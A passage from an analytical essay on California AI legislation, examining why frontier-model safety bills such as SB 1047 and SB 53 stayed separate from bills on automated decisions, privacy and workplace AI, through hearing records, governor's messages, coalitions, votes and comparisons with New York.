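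Some supporters of the rules did not consider AI and privacy separate subjects. Snow told KQED that rules on AI are part of privacy law because they govern how others use information about people. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said that policymakers had to discuss AI, social media and data privacy together. The 2024 drafts came closer to that view than any of the frontier bills.

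The rulemaking therefore differs from the bills, where bargaining weakened each measure but didn't separate the subjects. In the rulemaking, lobbying seems to have removed an overlap between privacy rules and the regulation of large AI models. That change came too late to have created the division, because SB 1047 had already treated catastrophic risk as a separate subject in early 2024, when the overlap was still in the agency's drafts.

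SB 53 sends frontier developers' safety reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the privacy agency's limited mandate also does not explain that choice. Lawmakers could have given the agency new work through a separate statute, as they did in 2023 when they put it in charge of the state's registry of data brokers. The agency was a plausible recipient for the reports because it already collected risk assessments from technology companies.

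## The reasons lawmakers, experts and the governor gave

The people involved in making these laws left plenty of evidence about why they wanted a law on catastrophic harm, but almost none about why that law should cover nothing else. If lawmakers separated frontier AI from automated decisions on purpose, we would expect someone to have explained why. Early statements are the strongest evidence, because legislators facing organised opposition tend to describe a bill in whatever way loses the fewest votes. Accounts from after a bill passes are the weakest, because by then everyone involved wants the result to look planned.

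### Wiener's early reasons

Wiener told the Assembly privacy committee on 18 June 2024 that the outline of SB 1047 he published in September 2023 had drawn little response and that the "heavy feedback" had started about two months before the hearing, around April, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Because the outline came before that feedback, it is the clearest evidence of his original intentions. He was already concentrating on weapons and cyberattacks in it, but he gave no reason for leaving out discrimination.

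Wiener's next detailed explanation appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of 2 April 2024, by which time trade groups had begun to oppose the bill. He argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it, but its performance on any particular task is harder to predict. Tests of the largest existing models, trained with about 10^25 operations, had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. Nobody could rule them out in a model ten times larger, so he wanted developers to test for them above 10^26 operations.

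This is a good reason to base testing requirements for catastrophic risk on size, but size is a much less suitable trigger for bias testing, because even a very simple program can discriminate. Wiener could have used that difference to defend separate laws, but he didn't mention it in the analysis. He acknowledged only that the bill's duties "will not address all of AI's risks and harms", without saying which risks he meant or who should deal with them.

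Wiener's reply in the same analysis to complaints that the bill would hurt innovation fits the coalition explanation better. He said that most AI startups, and all developers of AI applications, "would have zero new duties under SB 1047". Application developers include companies that sell hiring and tenant-screening software, so he could not have made this promise if he had added rules on biased hiring software to the bill. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, also assured the committee that the bill wouldn't burden businesses that merely use AI tools.

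The narrow scope was politically useful from early on, but that doesn't prove Wiener chose it for that reason. He may have first decided to focus on catastrophic harm and noticed the advantage later.

### The June 2024 hearing

By June, Wiener was defending the bill against many business lobbyists. He repeatedly called it "light touch" and listed proposals he had rejected: government licences for large models, a right for private citizens to sue, and strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it acted reasonably. He did not list rules on bias, though he would have had good reason to mention them if he had dropped them to reassure industry.

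Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member who later led the legislators' letter against the privacy agency's rules, asked Wiener what harm there would be in waiting. He answered that lawmakers had waited on data privacy and social media until the damage was done. He cited privacy as a warning about delay and did not suggest that SB 1047 would protect it.

Ari Kagan, speaking for the sponsor Economic Security California Action, said the bill focused on "an extremely narrow category of risks", such as AI knocking out the state's electric grid or causing a pandemic. He added that current models did not pose these risks but that the next generation might.

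The cost of testing was a more practical reason to treat large models differently. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that researches how to test AI models and took no position on the bill, estimated in testimony that testing for the bill's hazards took a few weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million, or a few percent of the price of a $100 million training run. A small company selling tenant-screening software could not afford that and would need different duties, though a single law could have set out both kinds.

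Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that nobody had complained to her about the definition of critical harm. She suggested that even the bill's opponents agreed these harms were worth preventing, and that their dispute was about duties and liability. There was no similar agreement on automated decisions, and CalChamber's chief complaint about AB 1018 was about which tools it covered. Because Wiener kept to mass casualties and enormous losses, he avoided an argument over scope that Bauer-Kahan faced with her own bills.

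### Whether anyone called the bills complements

At the same hearing, Bauer-Kahan compared SB 1047 with "my bill about risk assessments", presumably AB 2930. She said she and Wiener had discussed how many of CalChamber's members already carried out such assessments. She meant that both bills would require companies to do something familiar. She did not say that either bill covered what the other left out.

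Neither she nor Wiener said at that hearing that the bills complemented each other, and the April and June 2024 analyses of SB 1047 and the September 2025 analysis of SB 53 contain no such statement by either of them. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed AB 2930 under related legislation without explaining how the two bills were related. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared SB 53 at some length with the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill in New York. It did not present AB 1018 as a companion to SB 53, even though the committee's chair had written AB 1018 and the bill was awaiting a Senate vote that week.

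They may have said it in other hearings or in private. But if the two had agreed to divide the work, Wiener had good reason to mention it, because it would have answered the complaint that SB 1047 ignored important decisions about people. That he didn't is modest evidence that they had no such agreement.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the Legislature had sent him several proposals that year on current risks, including workforce disruption and risks to online privacy. He said he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. He thus treated catastrophic risk as one subject among several, each with its own legislation. However, the bills he signed did not include AB 2930, the main bill on automated decisions, which had died a month earlier. He was also explaining a veto, which gave him a reason to stress how much else he had approved.

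### What the expert group studied

The Japan Times (2024) reported that when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said he had asked leading experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis". He had just faulted the bill for ignoring critical decisions and sensitive data. Yet the group he set up was called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a name that doesn't refer to critical decisions or sensitive data.

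Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state Supreme Court justice, led the group. In the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), they said Newsom had asked them to study how California should approach "frontier artificial intelligence development". Because the group was assigned to study frontier models, its focus on them is not independent evidence that frontier AI belongs in a separate law from automated decisions and privacy.

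The group published its final report in June 2025. It called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. It also told policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning risks from these models beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines.

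The Assembly committee used this test to justify SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It reasoned that a search engine might help someone find out which pathogens are deadliest, but a frontier model could explain how to make a new one. It added that large cyberattacks used to require a skilled computer scientist.

That definition can't have come from the group's report, though, because the first draft of SB 1047 contained a very similar list of disasters 16 months earlier. The draft also had its own version of the marginal-risk test, counting only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee removed that wording in June 2024. It worried that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife.

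The test also does not clearly exclude bias. A frontier model may often add little risk, since employers discriminated long before they had AI, but if thousands of employers rely on the same few models, a single flaw could shut the same people out of jobs at all of them. That would be less likely with thousands of separately prejudiced managers. The committee warned that biases in a widely used model could cause failures across health care and finance, but it did not explain why SB 53 left that risk out.

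None of the passages the committee quoted from the group's report concerns bias, labour or privacy. The committee's account of those harms came mainly from the International AI Safety Report, written by nearly 100 experts from 30 countries. The committee noted that these harms had already had real effects, whereas loss of control and large-scale malicious harm were "less-established". The strength of the evidence therefore does not explain why SB 53 covered the less-established harms rather than bias.

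The committee reasonably argued for acting on the less certain risks because waiting for better evidence might leave too little time to prevent a disaster. That justifies covering catastrophes, but not leaving out harms that are already happening.

In its report's discussion of how to decide which models to regulate, the group agreed with other researchers that a "one-size-fits-all approach" was inadequate because different AI systems pose different risks. This gives the design explanation for separate laws some support, but it equally supports one law with several thresholds.

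Lawmakers did not follow all of the group's advice. The group cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies can build influential models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, but SB 53 reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The final bill also dropped outside audits, which the committee had said matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

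### Newsom's two messages on frontier AI

In September 2024, before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom said the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to CBS News. He was speaking at Dreamforce, a conference hosted by the software company Salesforce. He also mentioned innovation in his veto message, but mainly argued that the bill regulated the wrong things. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large systems even when they performed basic functions, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

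Newsom did not ask for a law on automated decisions, though one could read this as a request for one. He defined none of these terms, and a "high-risk environment" could be a power station or a personnel department. He also agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He may only have wanted a law on catastrophic risk that took account of how people use a model.

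Opponents of SB 1047 had already made both of Newsom's complaints about its scope. In the spring, a coalition led by CalChamber told the Senate Judiciary Committee that smaller models could present much greater risks than larger ones. The Assembly committee recorded that by June the coalition was objecting that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". Newsom could have reached the same view independently, and the objections may have been right. But because the industry wanted him to raise them, we can't tell from them whether he acted from conviction or under pressure.

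Legislators were also already aware of the objection about model size. In June, the Assembly committee had accepted that models above the threshold might turn out to be harmless and that smaller ones might become dangerous, so it wanted the threshold to be adjustable.

A year later, in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) praised SB 53 for building on the expert group's report and emphasised the lack of federal AI standards. He did not mention critical decisions, sensitive data or whether a model's size was a good measure of its danger. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and still did not cover smaller models, so much of his 2024 criticism also applied to it. His complaint about strict standards for basic functions applied much less, because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

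Newsom's staff had also helped to shape the new bill, so it is not surprising that he found it better balanced. In the Office of the Governor's release, Wiener thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation".

### Whether one principle fits all four decisions

Newsom vetoed SB 7 two weeks after signing SB 53. SB 7 would have regulated AI based on its use in important decisions about people. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for ignoring such uses, but he objected to SB 7's broad notice requirements and its overlap with the privacy agency's rules. In September 2026, he signed the narrower SB 947.

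The table compares three principles that might explain these decisions. A principle fits if the answer is no for both vetoed bills and yes for both signed ones.

| Bill | Newsom's decision | Did it regulate AI by use? | Did it avoid overlapping with other rules? | Was its burden in proportion to the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | No | Mostly | No, in his view |
| SB 53 | Signed, 2025 | No | Mostly | Yes, in his view |
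| SB 7 | Vetoed, 2025 | Yes | No | No, in his view |
| SB 947 | Signed, 2026 | Yes | Only partly | Presumably |

A preference for regulating AI by its use rather than its size can't explain why Newsom signed SB 53 or vetoed SB 7. A wish to avoid overlapping rules fits the SB 7 veto well, and Newsom raised a similar concern in his SB 53 message, saying that businesses should not face duplicate state and federal requirements. But that wish doesn't explain his veto of SB 1047, and it fits poorly with SB 947, which left the privacy agency's rules in force. Most of the duties those rules impose on automated decisions don't begin until January 2027, so Newsom could not have learned from experience between 2025 and 2026 that the rules were too weak.

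The strongest reading in the governor's favour is that he judged the bills by proportion, a view he could hold sincerely and still make all four decisions. On this view, a law may impose heavy duties only if it targets a serious harm precisely, and a law with a cruder target must impose lighter ones. SB 1047 combined a crude measure of danger with audits, shutdown requirements and a ban on some releases. SB 53 kept the crude measure but mainly required disclosure. SB 7 required notices about a wide range of workplace software, whereas SB 947 applies its strictest rule to a specific and serious event, a worker losing their job or being disciplined because of software alone.

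The principle as stated might have allowed SB 7's notices, though, because they were a fairly light duty with a broad target, much like SB 53's disclosures. Newsom's defender has to add that SB 53 burdens a handful of rich companies, while SB 7 would have burdened a great many employers. That is a sensible addition, but the principle will be hard to prove wrong if new considerations can be added whenever a case doesn't fit.

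The four decisions fit a less flattering pattern equally well, in which Newsom vetoed each broad bill and signed its narrower successor. The two accounts would predict different decisions on a narrow, well-targeted bill that business fiercely opposed and no powerful group supported. SB 947 isn't a clean test, because organised labour was pressing him to sign it.

Even if Newsom followed a consistent principle, it would explain how strict each law is but not why there are two kinds. He had to accept or reject each bill whole, and no bill combining duties on frontier developers with rules on private companies' automated decisions reached him. AB 2930 and AB 1018, the general bills on automated decisions, didn't reach him either, so he never had to say what he thought of such a law.

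### What would make the reasons better evidence

Politicians choose the reasons they give with an audience in mind, and even a sincere reason may be only part of the truth. Wiener could have believed that catastrophic risks were the most urgent and also known that rules on hiring software would bring every large employer into the fight over the bill. He had no need to mention that concern in public. Later descriptions can also make separate decisions look like a plan. Newsom's office called the state's AI laws a single "framework" in 2026, but neither of his messages on the frontier bills sets out a plan for one.

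In the veto message, Newsom wrote that a California-only approach to catastrophic risk might well be warranted. This went against business groups, which had been asking the state to follow federal guidance, and he acted on it a year later by signing SB 53. Both facts make the statement better evidence of what he believed than his criticism of size thresholds, which pleased the bill's opponents and which he did not repeat when he signed SB 53.

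Private records from the time would help most to explain why lawmakers wrote separate bills. Wiener's and Bauer-Kahan's offices may have discussed in 2023 who would handle which subject. Evidence that they agreed to write separate bills because the harms needed different rules would support the design explanation, while a warning that bias provisions would lose votes would support the coalition explanation.

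The most useful records of Newsom's reasons are probably his office's files on each bill, which usually include state agencies' advice on whether to sign. California governors normally send their bill files to the State Archives when they leave office, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027. If the file on SB 7 shows that his advisers raised the overlap with the privacy rules before business groups did, that objection will deserve more weight.

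## Supporters, opponents, votes and money

The frontier AI bills and the automated-decision bills had partly different supporters and opponents, so coalitions may help explain why the two subjects stayed separate. Most of the AI safety groups that supported the frontier bills stayed out of the debate over automated decisions, and the banks and hospitals that opposed AB 1018 did not oppose SB 53. But the sponsors of AB 1018 also supported SB 53, and the same core group of business associations opposed nearly all the bills.

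### Who backed and fought each bill

Most of the evidence comes from the analyses that legislative staff write before a vote, which list the organisations that have registered a position. These lists are useful but messy. The Senate floor analysis of AB 1018 seems to count two opponents twice. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 quotes at length from Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group that opposed the bill, but does not list it. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 947 names the state's labour federation as the only sponsor, but a release from the federation says the Teamsters co-sponsored the bill (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026).

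Unlike the other bills, AB 2930 had no outside sponsor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024) calls it "author-sponsored", meaning that Bauer-Kahan brought it herself.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main supporters | Main opponents | Last floor votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | Future of Life Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | CalChamber, OpenAI, Meta | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Vetoed |
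| SB 53 (2025) | Economic Security California Action, Encode, Secure AI Project | AI safety groups, SEIU California, the labour federation, TechEquity Action | CalChamber, TechNet and six other business groups | Assembly 45–7, Senate 29–8 | Signed |
| AB 2930 (2024) | None | TechEquity, Workday, Microsoft | CalChamber and other business groups | Passed the Assembly; no final Senate vote | Died |
| AB 1018 (2025–26) | SEIU California, TechEquity Action | The labour federation; civil rights, consumer and privacy groups | CalChamber, banks, insurers, hospitals, the courts | Assembly 50–16; no final Senate vote | Died |
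| SB 7 (2025) | California Federation of Labor Unions | Unions | CalChamber and other employers' groups | Senate 27–10, Assembly 45–17 | Vetoed |
| SB 947 (2026) | California Federation of Labor Unions, Teamsters | TechEquity Action, Electronic Frontier Foundation, California Nurses Association | CalChamber, Uber, Lyft, cities and counties | Assembly 53–14, Senate 28–10 | Signed |

The Assembly's 45 to 7 vote on SB 53 is the first count, from before the roll call was available. The Senate's 27 to 10 vote on SB 7 dates from June 2025, three months before the Assembly voted, and is recorded in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025). The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) records the Senate's last vote on SB 53.

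Some companies supported bills that would regulate them. Workday, which sells personnel software, and Microsoft backed AB 2930 in 2024, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. A developer that already tests its products may welcome a law that makes its competitors do the same. AB 2930, which would also have imposed duties on developers' customers, failed despite this support.

### Groups that worked on both subjects

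Staff compiled the lists in the September 2025 analyses of SB 53 and AB 1018 within a day of each other, so they can be compared directly. SB 53 had 48 listed supporters and AB 1018 had 57. Eight groups supported both bills, if the two slightly different names for Tech Oversight refer to one organisation.

The eight groups that supported both SB 53 and AB 1018 are a small share, but they include some of the most important groups. AB 1018's two sponsors, SEIU California and TechEquity Action, supported SB 53. Economic Security California Action, which sponsored both frontier bills, supported AB 1018. The labour federation, Common Sense Media and Oakland Privacy also supported SB 53 and AB 1018.

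| Group | SB 53 | AB 1018 in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Supporter | Not listed |
| SEIU California | Supporter | Sponsor | Not listed |
| TechEquity Action | Supporter | Sponsor | Supporter |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Supporter | Supporter | Sponsor |
| Future of Life Institute | Supporter | Not listed | Not listed |
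| University of California | Supporter | Opponent | Not listed |
| California Hospital Association | Not listed | Opponent | Opponent |
| CalChamber | Opponent | Opponent | Opponent |
| TechNet | Opponent | Opponent | Opponent |

Unions and technology-equity groups supported the frontier bill, but the organisations that work mainly on catastrophic risk did not sign up to support AB 1018. Its listed supporters do not include Encode and Secure AI Project, the other two sponsors of SB 53, or Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Nothing in the analyses suggests that any of these groups wanted AB 1018 to fail, and a small group that works on one subject may save its time for that subject.

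TechEquity seems to have treated the two kinds of bill as parts of one agenda. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* quotes its chief program officer, Samantha Gordon, after AB 2930, the discrimination bill, had died and while Wiener's SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk. She said the failure of AB 2930 was one reason California's AI rules still had "gaping holes", but she called the passage of SB 1047 important progress. The lists show no sign that groups like hers saw the frontier bills as a distraction from present harms, a view that might have split the supporters of a combined bill.

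The University of California supported SB 53 and opposed AB 1018, and its interests explain both positions well enough. SB 53 included plans for a public computing cluster that the university might host. AB 1018 would have applied to the university's hospitals, which expected compliance to cost $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year after that.

Seven of the eight groups listed as opponents of SB 53 were also listed as opponents of AB 1018. The eighth, a market research association, opposed SB 947 unless it was amended.

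Chamber of Progress made an argument against SB 53 that is hard to reconcile with its positions on other bills. It objected that SB 53 used computing cost to decide which models to cover, and said a better threshold would consider "deployment context, and specific use cases". It also opposed AB 1018 and SB 947, which did regulate specific uses. That isn't strictly a contradiction, since one can favour rules on uses in general and dislike both of these bills. But separate bills let an opponent ask for rules on uses in one hearing and oppose them in another, which would have been harder with a single bill containing both kinds of rule.

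### What the votes can and can't tell us

Some legislators supported both frontier AI rules and automated-decision rules. Wiener voted for SB 7 on the Senate floor, for AB 1018 in committee and, according to the Senate floor analysis of SB 947, for that bill in committee in April 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) shows Bauer-Kahan voting for SB 1047, which passed the committee 8 to 0 with three Republicans not voting. Even Jacqui Irwin, who led the legislators' letter against the privacy agency's draft rules, voted for SB 1047 in that committee and for AB 1018 on the Assembly floor.

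On 28 May 2025 the Senate passed SB 53, on frontier AI, by 37 to 0. Five days later it passed SB 7, on workplace AI, by 27 to 10. The ten senators who voted no were all Republicans who had voted for SB 53. At first sight, both parties could support regulating frontier AI but not workplace AI.

The comparison overstates support for SB 53, though, because the May vote came before Wiener added the safety duties. After he added them, eight senators voted against the bill. Republican support was linked to how mild a bill was at least as much as to its subject. Democrats' votes hardly differed between the two bills. Every senator who voted for SB 7 had also voted for SB 53, except those who had not voted on it.

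A bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate regardless of how many members vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting no but is harder to use against a member in a campaign. All 16 votes against AB 1018 in the Assembly came from Republicans. Another 13 members, ten of them Democrats, did not vote. Some were probably absent, but others may have wanted to avoid openly opposing the unions.

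The Senate never held a final vote on AB 2930 or AB 1018, so no senator had to go on record against either bill. We can't tell whether AB 1018 was one vote short in August 2026 or ten, or whether its supporters had the votes but feared a veto.

### Wiener's request to shelve AB 1018

The Senate gave final approval to SB 53, Wiener's frontier AI bill, on 13 September 2025. The same day, AB 1018, the bias bill, went onto the inactive file at his request. Someone looking for a trade might conclude that he gave up AB 1018 to get SB 53 passed.

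Wiener most likely asked to shelve the bill because he was managing it on the Senate floor. FastDemocracy's entry doesn't give his role, but such a request normally comes from the senator handling the bill. Assembly members can't make motions on the Senate floor, so a senator has to manage their bills there. In one CalMatters transcript, Senator Bill Dodd, acting as floor manager, presents a horse-racing bill "on behalf of" its Assembly author. In another, the presiding officer warns Assembly members that many of their bills still lack Senate floor managers and can't be taken up without them.

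The order of events is also consistent with a request that was not hostile to AB 1018. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office announced the delay in its *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) on 12 September, the day before the request. CalMatters' *AB 2930* records that AB 2930 went onto the inactive file a year earlier at the request of Senator Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. He later voted for AB 1018, SB 7 and SB 947, which suggests that such a request does not necessarily signal opposition.

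So I don't think the request is evidence of a trade. It doesn't rule one out either, because somebody decided that AB 1018 should wait, whoever made the formal motion. According to LAist, the delay was meant to allow talks with Newsom and with more than 70 opponents, so the governor was part of the bargaining even though the bill never reached him.

### How many enemies each bill made

SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of companies, while SB 7 and SB 947 could reach California's hundreds of thousands of employers, though many of them don't use automated decision software. Mahoney (2024) told the privacy agency's board in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* that AB 2930, before its last amendments, could apply to businesses, non-profits and government agencies. AB 1018 was similarly broad.

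The bill that covered more organisations drew more opposition. Eight groups, all business or technology associations, were listed against SB 53, compared with more than 80 against AB 1018. About twenty of AB 1018's opponents represented lenders, insurers and other financial firms, about a dozen represented doctors, hospitals and health plans, and another dozen were local chambers of commerce from places like Elk Grove and Folsom. These organisations had reason to care about a bill on credit scores or staffing software, but not about a safety framework at OpenAI.

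Their objections were also specific. A coalition of financial groups argued that federal law already makes lenders explain a refusal and let people dispute the data behind it. It added that a right to appeal would require a kind of manual underwriting that the mortgage industry has not regularly used for nearly three decades. That may be a reason to exempt mortgages, but it is unrelated to the frontier AI question of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

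Some of the most damaging opposition came from government. The Judicial Council of California, which runs the state's courts, opposed AB 1018 unless Bauer-Kahan amended it, but shared her aim of keeping people responsible for decisions (*Senate Floor Alert*, 2025). The courts use software to assess whether defendants are safe to release before trial. Legislative staff warned that the courts could lose these tools, because the universities, non-profits and other states that build them would have little incentive to comply with a California law.

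The cost estimates were very far apart:

| Who would pay | SB 53 | AB 1018, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| State Department of Justice | About $2 million a year | Up to $2.5 million |
| Other state agencies | About $2.5 million to plan the computing cluster | Possibly hundreds of millions a year in total |
| Local government | None estimated | Possibly hundreds of millions a year |
| Courts | Some extra cases | Likely hundreds of millions a year |

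The larger cost estimates are uncertain because they depended on what counted as an ADS, and the agencies themselves didn't know. The State Water Board feared that the definition would cover Excel workbooks. The prison system reported that it used no ADS, then listed several tools for predicting reoffending that might count as one. CalMatters points out that in May 2025 the state's technology department had concluded that no state agency used a high-risk automated system, which is hard to reconcile with estimated costs of hundreds of millions of dollars. Bauer-Kahan said the estimates surprised her. Still, legislators balancing a budget would have seen one AI bill that cost a few million dollars and another that might cost a hundred times as much.

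The number of opponents is a poor guide to whether a bill becomes law, because it doesn't measure their influence. SB 947 had more than 50 opponents and passed. SB 1047 would have placed its heaviest duties on very few companies, but some of the richest of them fought it fiercely and the governor vetoed it. A large coalition of employers with moderate objections can stop a bill, and so can a small group of very determined developers.

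### What is known about the money

California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. CalChamber follows hundreds of bills in a session, so its total is a poor guide to what it spent on AB 1018 or SB 53.

Claims about particular bills tend to come from people with a stake in them. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions, said in September 2026 that the workplace bills became law despite "millions of dollars spent to defeat them". The release quoting her gives no total or source. She may well be right, but readers would also need to know what the unions spent to put the figure in context.

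Campaign money is larger and even harder to connect to a bill. San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI* reports that Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had set up political committees to support pro-AI candidates. One national committee, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. These committees give legislators a reason to be careful about any AI bill, so they can't explain why California has separate laws for frontier AI and for automated decisions and privacy.

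Companies also applied pressure that doesn't appear on disclosure forms. Wong (2025), in *State Yields on AI Laws*, describes California's tech companies telling the state's politicians that year that they would leave unless the politicians backed down from restrictive AI rules. Activists told Wong that the threat had worked. Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly privacy committee, explained the logic to a group of students in February 2026. "I wouldn't want to be the governor who caused a recession," she said, especially one who might be running for federal office. She was guessing at Newsom's thinking, but her guess is interesting because she worked for the committee that heard these bills. Within days, unions were also using his possible run for federal office to push him in the opposite direction.

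### The unions' campaign of 2026

Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025, along with several other AI bills that unions supported. Union leaders responded at a press conference near the Capitol on 4 February 2026. They included Shuler and Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions and a former Assembly member. According to the Mendocino Voice's *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026), their message was that Newsom must address what AI does to workers if he wants to be president.

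Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reports that labour leaders from Nevada and other important Democratic primary states took part. Californian unions could make Newsom's last year in office unpleasant, but the involvement of unions that could affect whether he won the nomination made the threat more credible. His spokesperson replied that the governor had already led California to the most comprehensive and pro-worker approach to AI in the country.

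The Legislature then sent Newsom nine AI bills sponsored by the labour federation, the Teamsters, the nurses' and communications workers' unions, and SAG-AFTRA, which had also urged him to sign SB 1047 two years before. In September Shuler wrote to him that the nine were "a floor to protect workers from the worst abuse of AI", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). Newsom also travelled that month to South Carolina, the first state to vote in the 2028 Democratic primary.

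On 30 September, the last day for decisions, he finished with seven signatures and two vetoes, as reported by Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. Besides SB 947, the laws he signed that day:

- require employers to say more about layoffs that AI causes
- ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms
- stop employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions or collecting data from their brains
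- keep licensed professionals, not AI, in charge of clinical decisions

One of the two vetoed bills would have prohibited replacing mental health workers with AI, and the other would have protected health workers who refuse to follow an AI system's recommendation.

The unions were mostly pleased. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health provider Kaiser Permanente, called the result "a big win for us" despite the vetoes. She has a hoarse voice and has struggled with software that scores her empathy. Gonzalez was less pleased with SB 947, which she thought should have been stronger. By then it no longer included an appeals process, workers' right to sue, or coverage of contractors. Uber and Lyft, whose drivers are mostly contractors, had opposed the June version, which covered contractors.

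Newsom did not immediately get an endorsement in return. An AFL-CIO spokesperson said it was too soon to discuss one.

SB 7 and SB 947 had the same author and sponsor, but Newsom vetoed SB 7 and signed SB 947 after the unions had made a veto politically riskier. SB 947 also dropped most of what he had objected to in SB 7, so he might have signed it without any campaign. Public feeling had changed too. By September 2026, AI systems breaking into other computers had been in the news for weeks, and polls found that losing jobs was Americans' main worry about AI. My guess is that the campaign mattered a good deal, mainly because the unions announced their terms in advance and he then met most of them, though the two vetoes show that he could still refuse.

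The pressure was also aimed at the governor, so it could help only bills that reached his desk. AB 1018 failed in the Senate even though a powerful union sponsored it and the labour federation supported it. Many groups defended its protections for tenants, borrowers and patients, but none of them could offer Newsom help in Nevada. That probably partly explains why California has a law on firing by software but no comparable law on renting or lending.

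Frontier bills did not need this kind of help. Newsom signed SB 53 four months before the press conference, and in September 2026 he signed Bauer-Kahan and McNerney's two bills on outside review of AI models. Neither of those two bills appears in the labour federation's account of its victories.

### Whether the coalitions came first

These records help explain why the bills passed or failed more than why the two subjects were in separate bills. They show a strong incentive to keep automated decisions out of SB 53, which had eight listed opponents and might otherwise have drawn dozens more among banks, hospitals and employers. But the list is also short because the bill was narrow, since hospitals would not oppose a bill that did not regulate them. By 2025 the subjects had been in separate bills for two years, and the coalitions had formed around those existing bills.

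The sponsors of the first bills are more informative because they were involved from the start. AB 2930 was Bauer-Kahan's own project. Three outside groups sponsored SB 1047 with Wiener, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which exists to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and so had an obvious reason to propose a bill on them. On this account, the frontier bill left out bias because its sponsors were concerned with something else, and nobody had to bargain it away or weigh the drawbacks of including it. This is a milder version of the coalition explanation than its supporters usually have in mind. It fits Economic Security California Action less well, since that group also sponsored SB 1047 but cared enough about automated decisions to support AB 1018 a year later.

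## How other governments divide the same subjects

If California's own politics caused the division, governments with different politics should often divide the subjects differently. New York separates them much as California does, but Connecticut and the European Union (EU) each put both in one act, and Colorado has legislated on only one. Even the combined acts set different rules for large models and for decisions about people. The subjects may well need separate rules, but governments can choose whether to put those rules in separate laws.

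| Government | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Automated decisions about people | Same act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, in force | Privacy, civil rights and workplace rules; general bill failed | No |
| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | General bill passed only the Senate | No |
| Colorado | No law | General law, due to start in January 2027 | Only one subject covered |
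| Connecticut | Whistleblower protections only | Employment decisions only | Yes |
| European Union | Duties on the largest general-purpose models | Duties on high-risk uses | Yes, in separate chapters |
| United States (federal) | No statute | No statute specific to AI | Failed 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws on both |

### New York

New York's frontier law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required annual outside audits, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

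Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its entire text with California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The final version does not ban the release of any model or require audits. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, matches SB 53's almost word for word, so it leaves out biased hiring for the same reasons.

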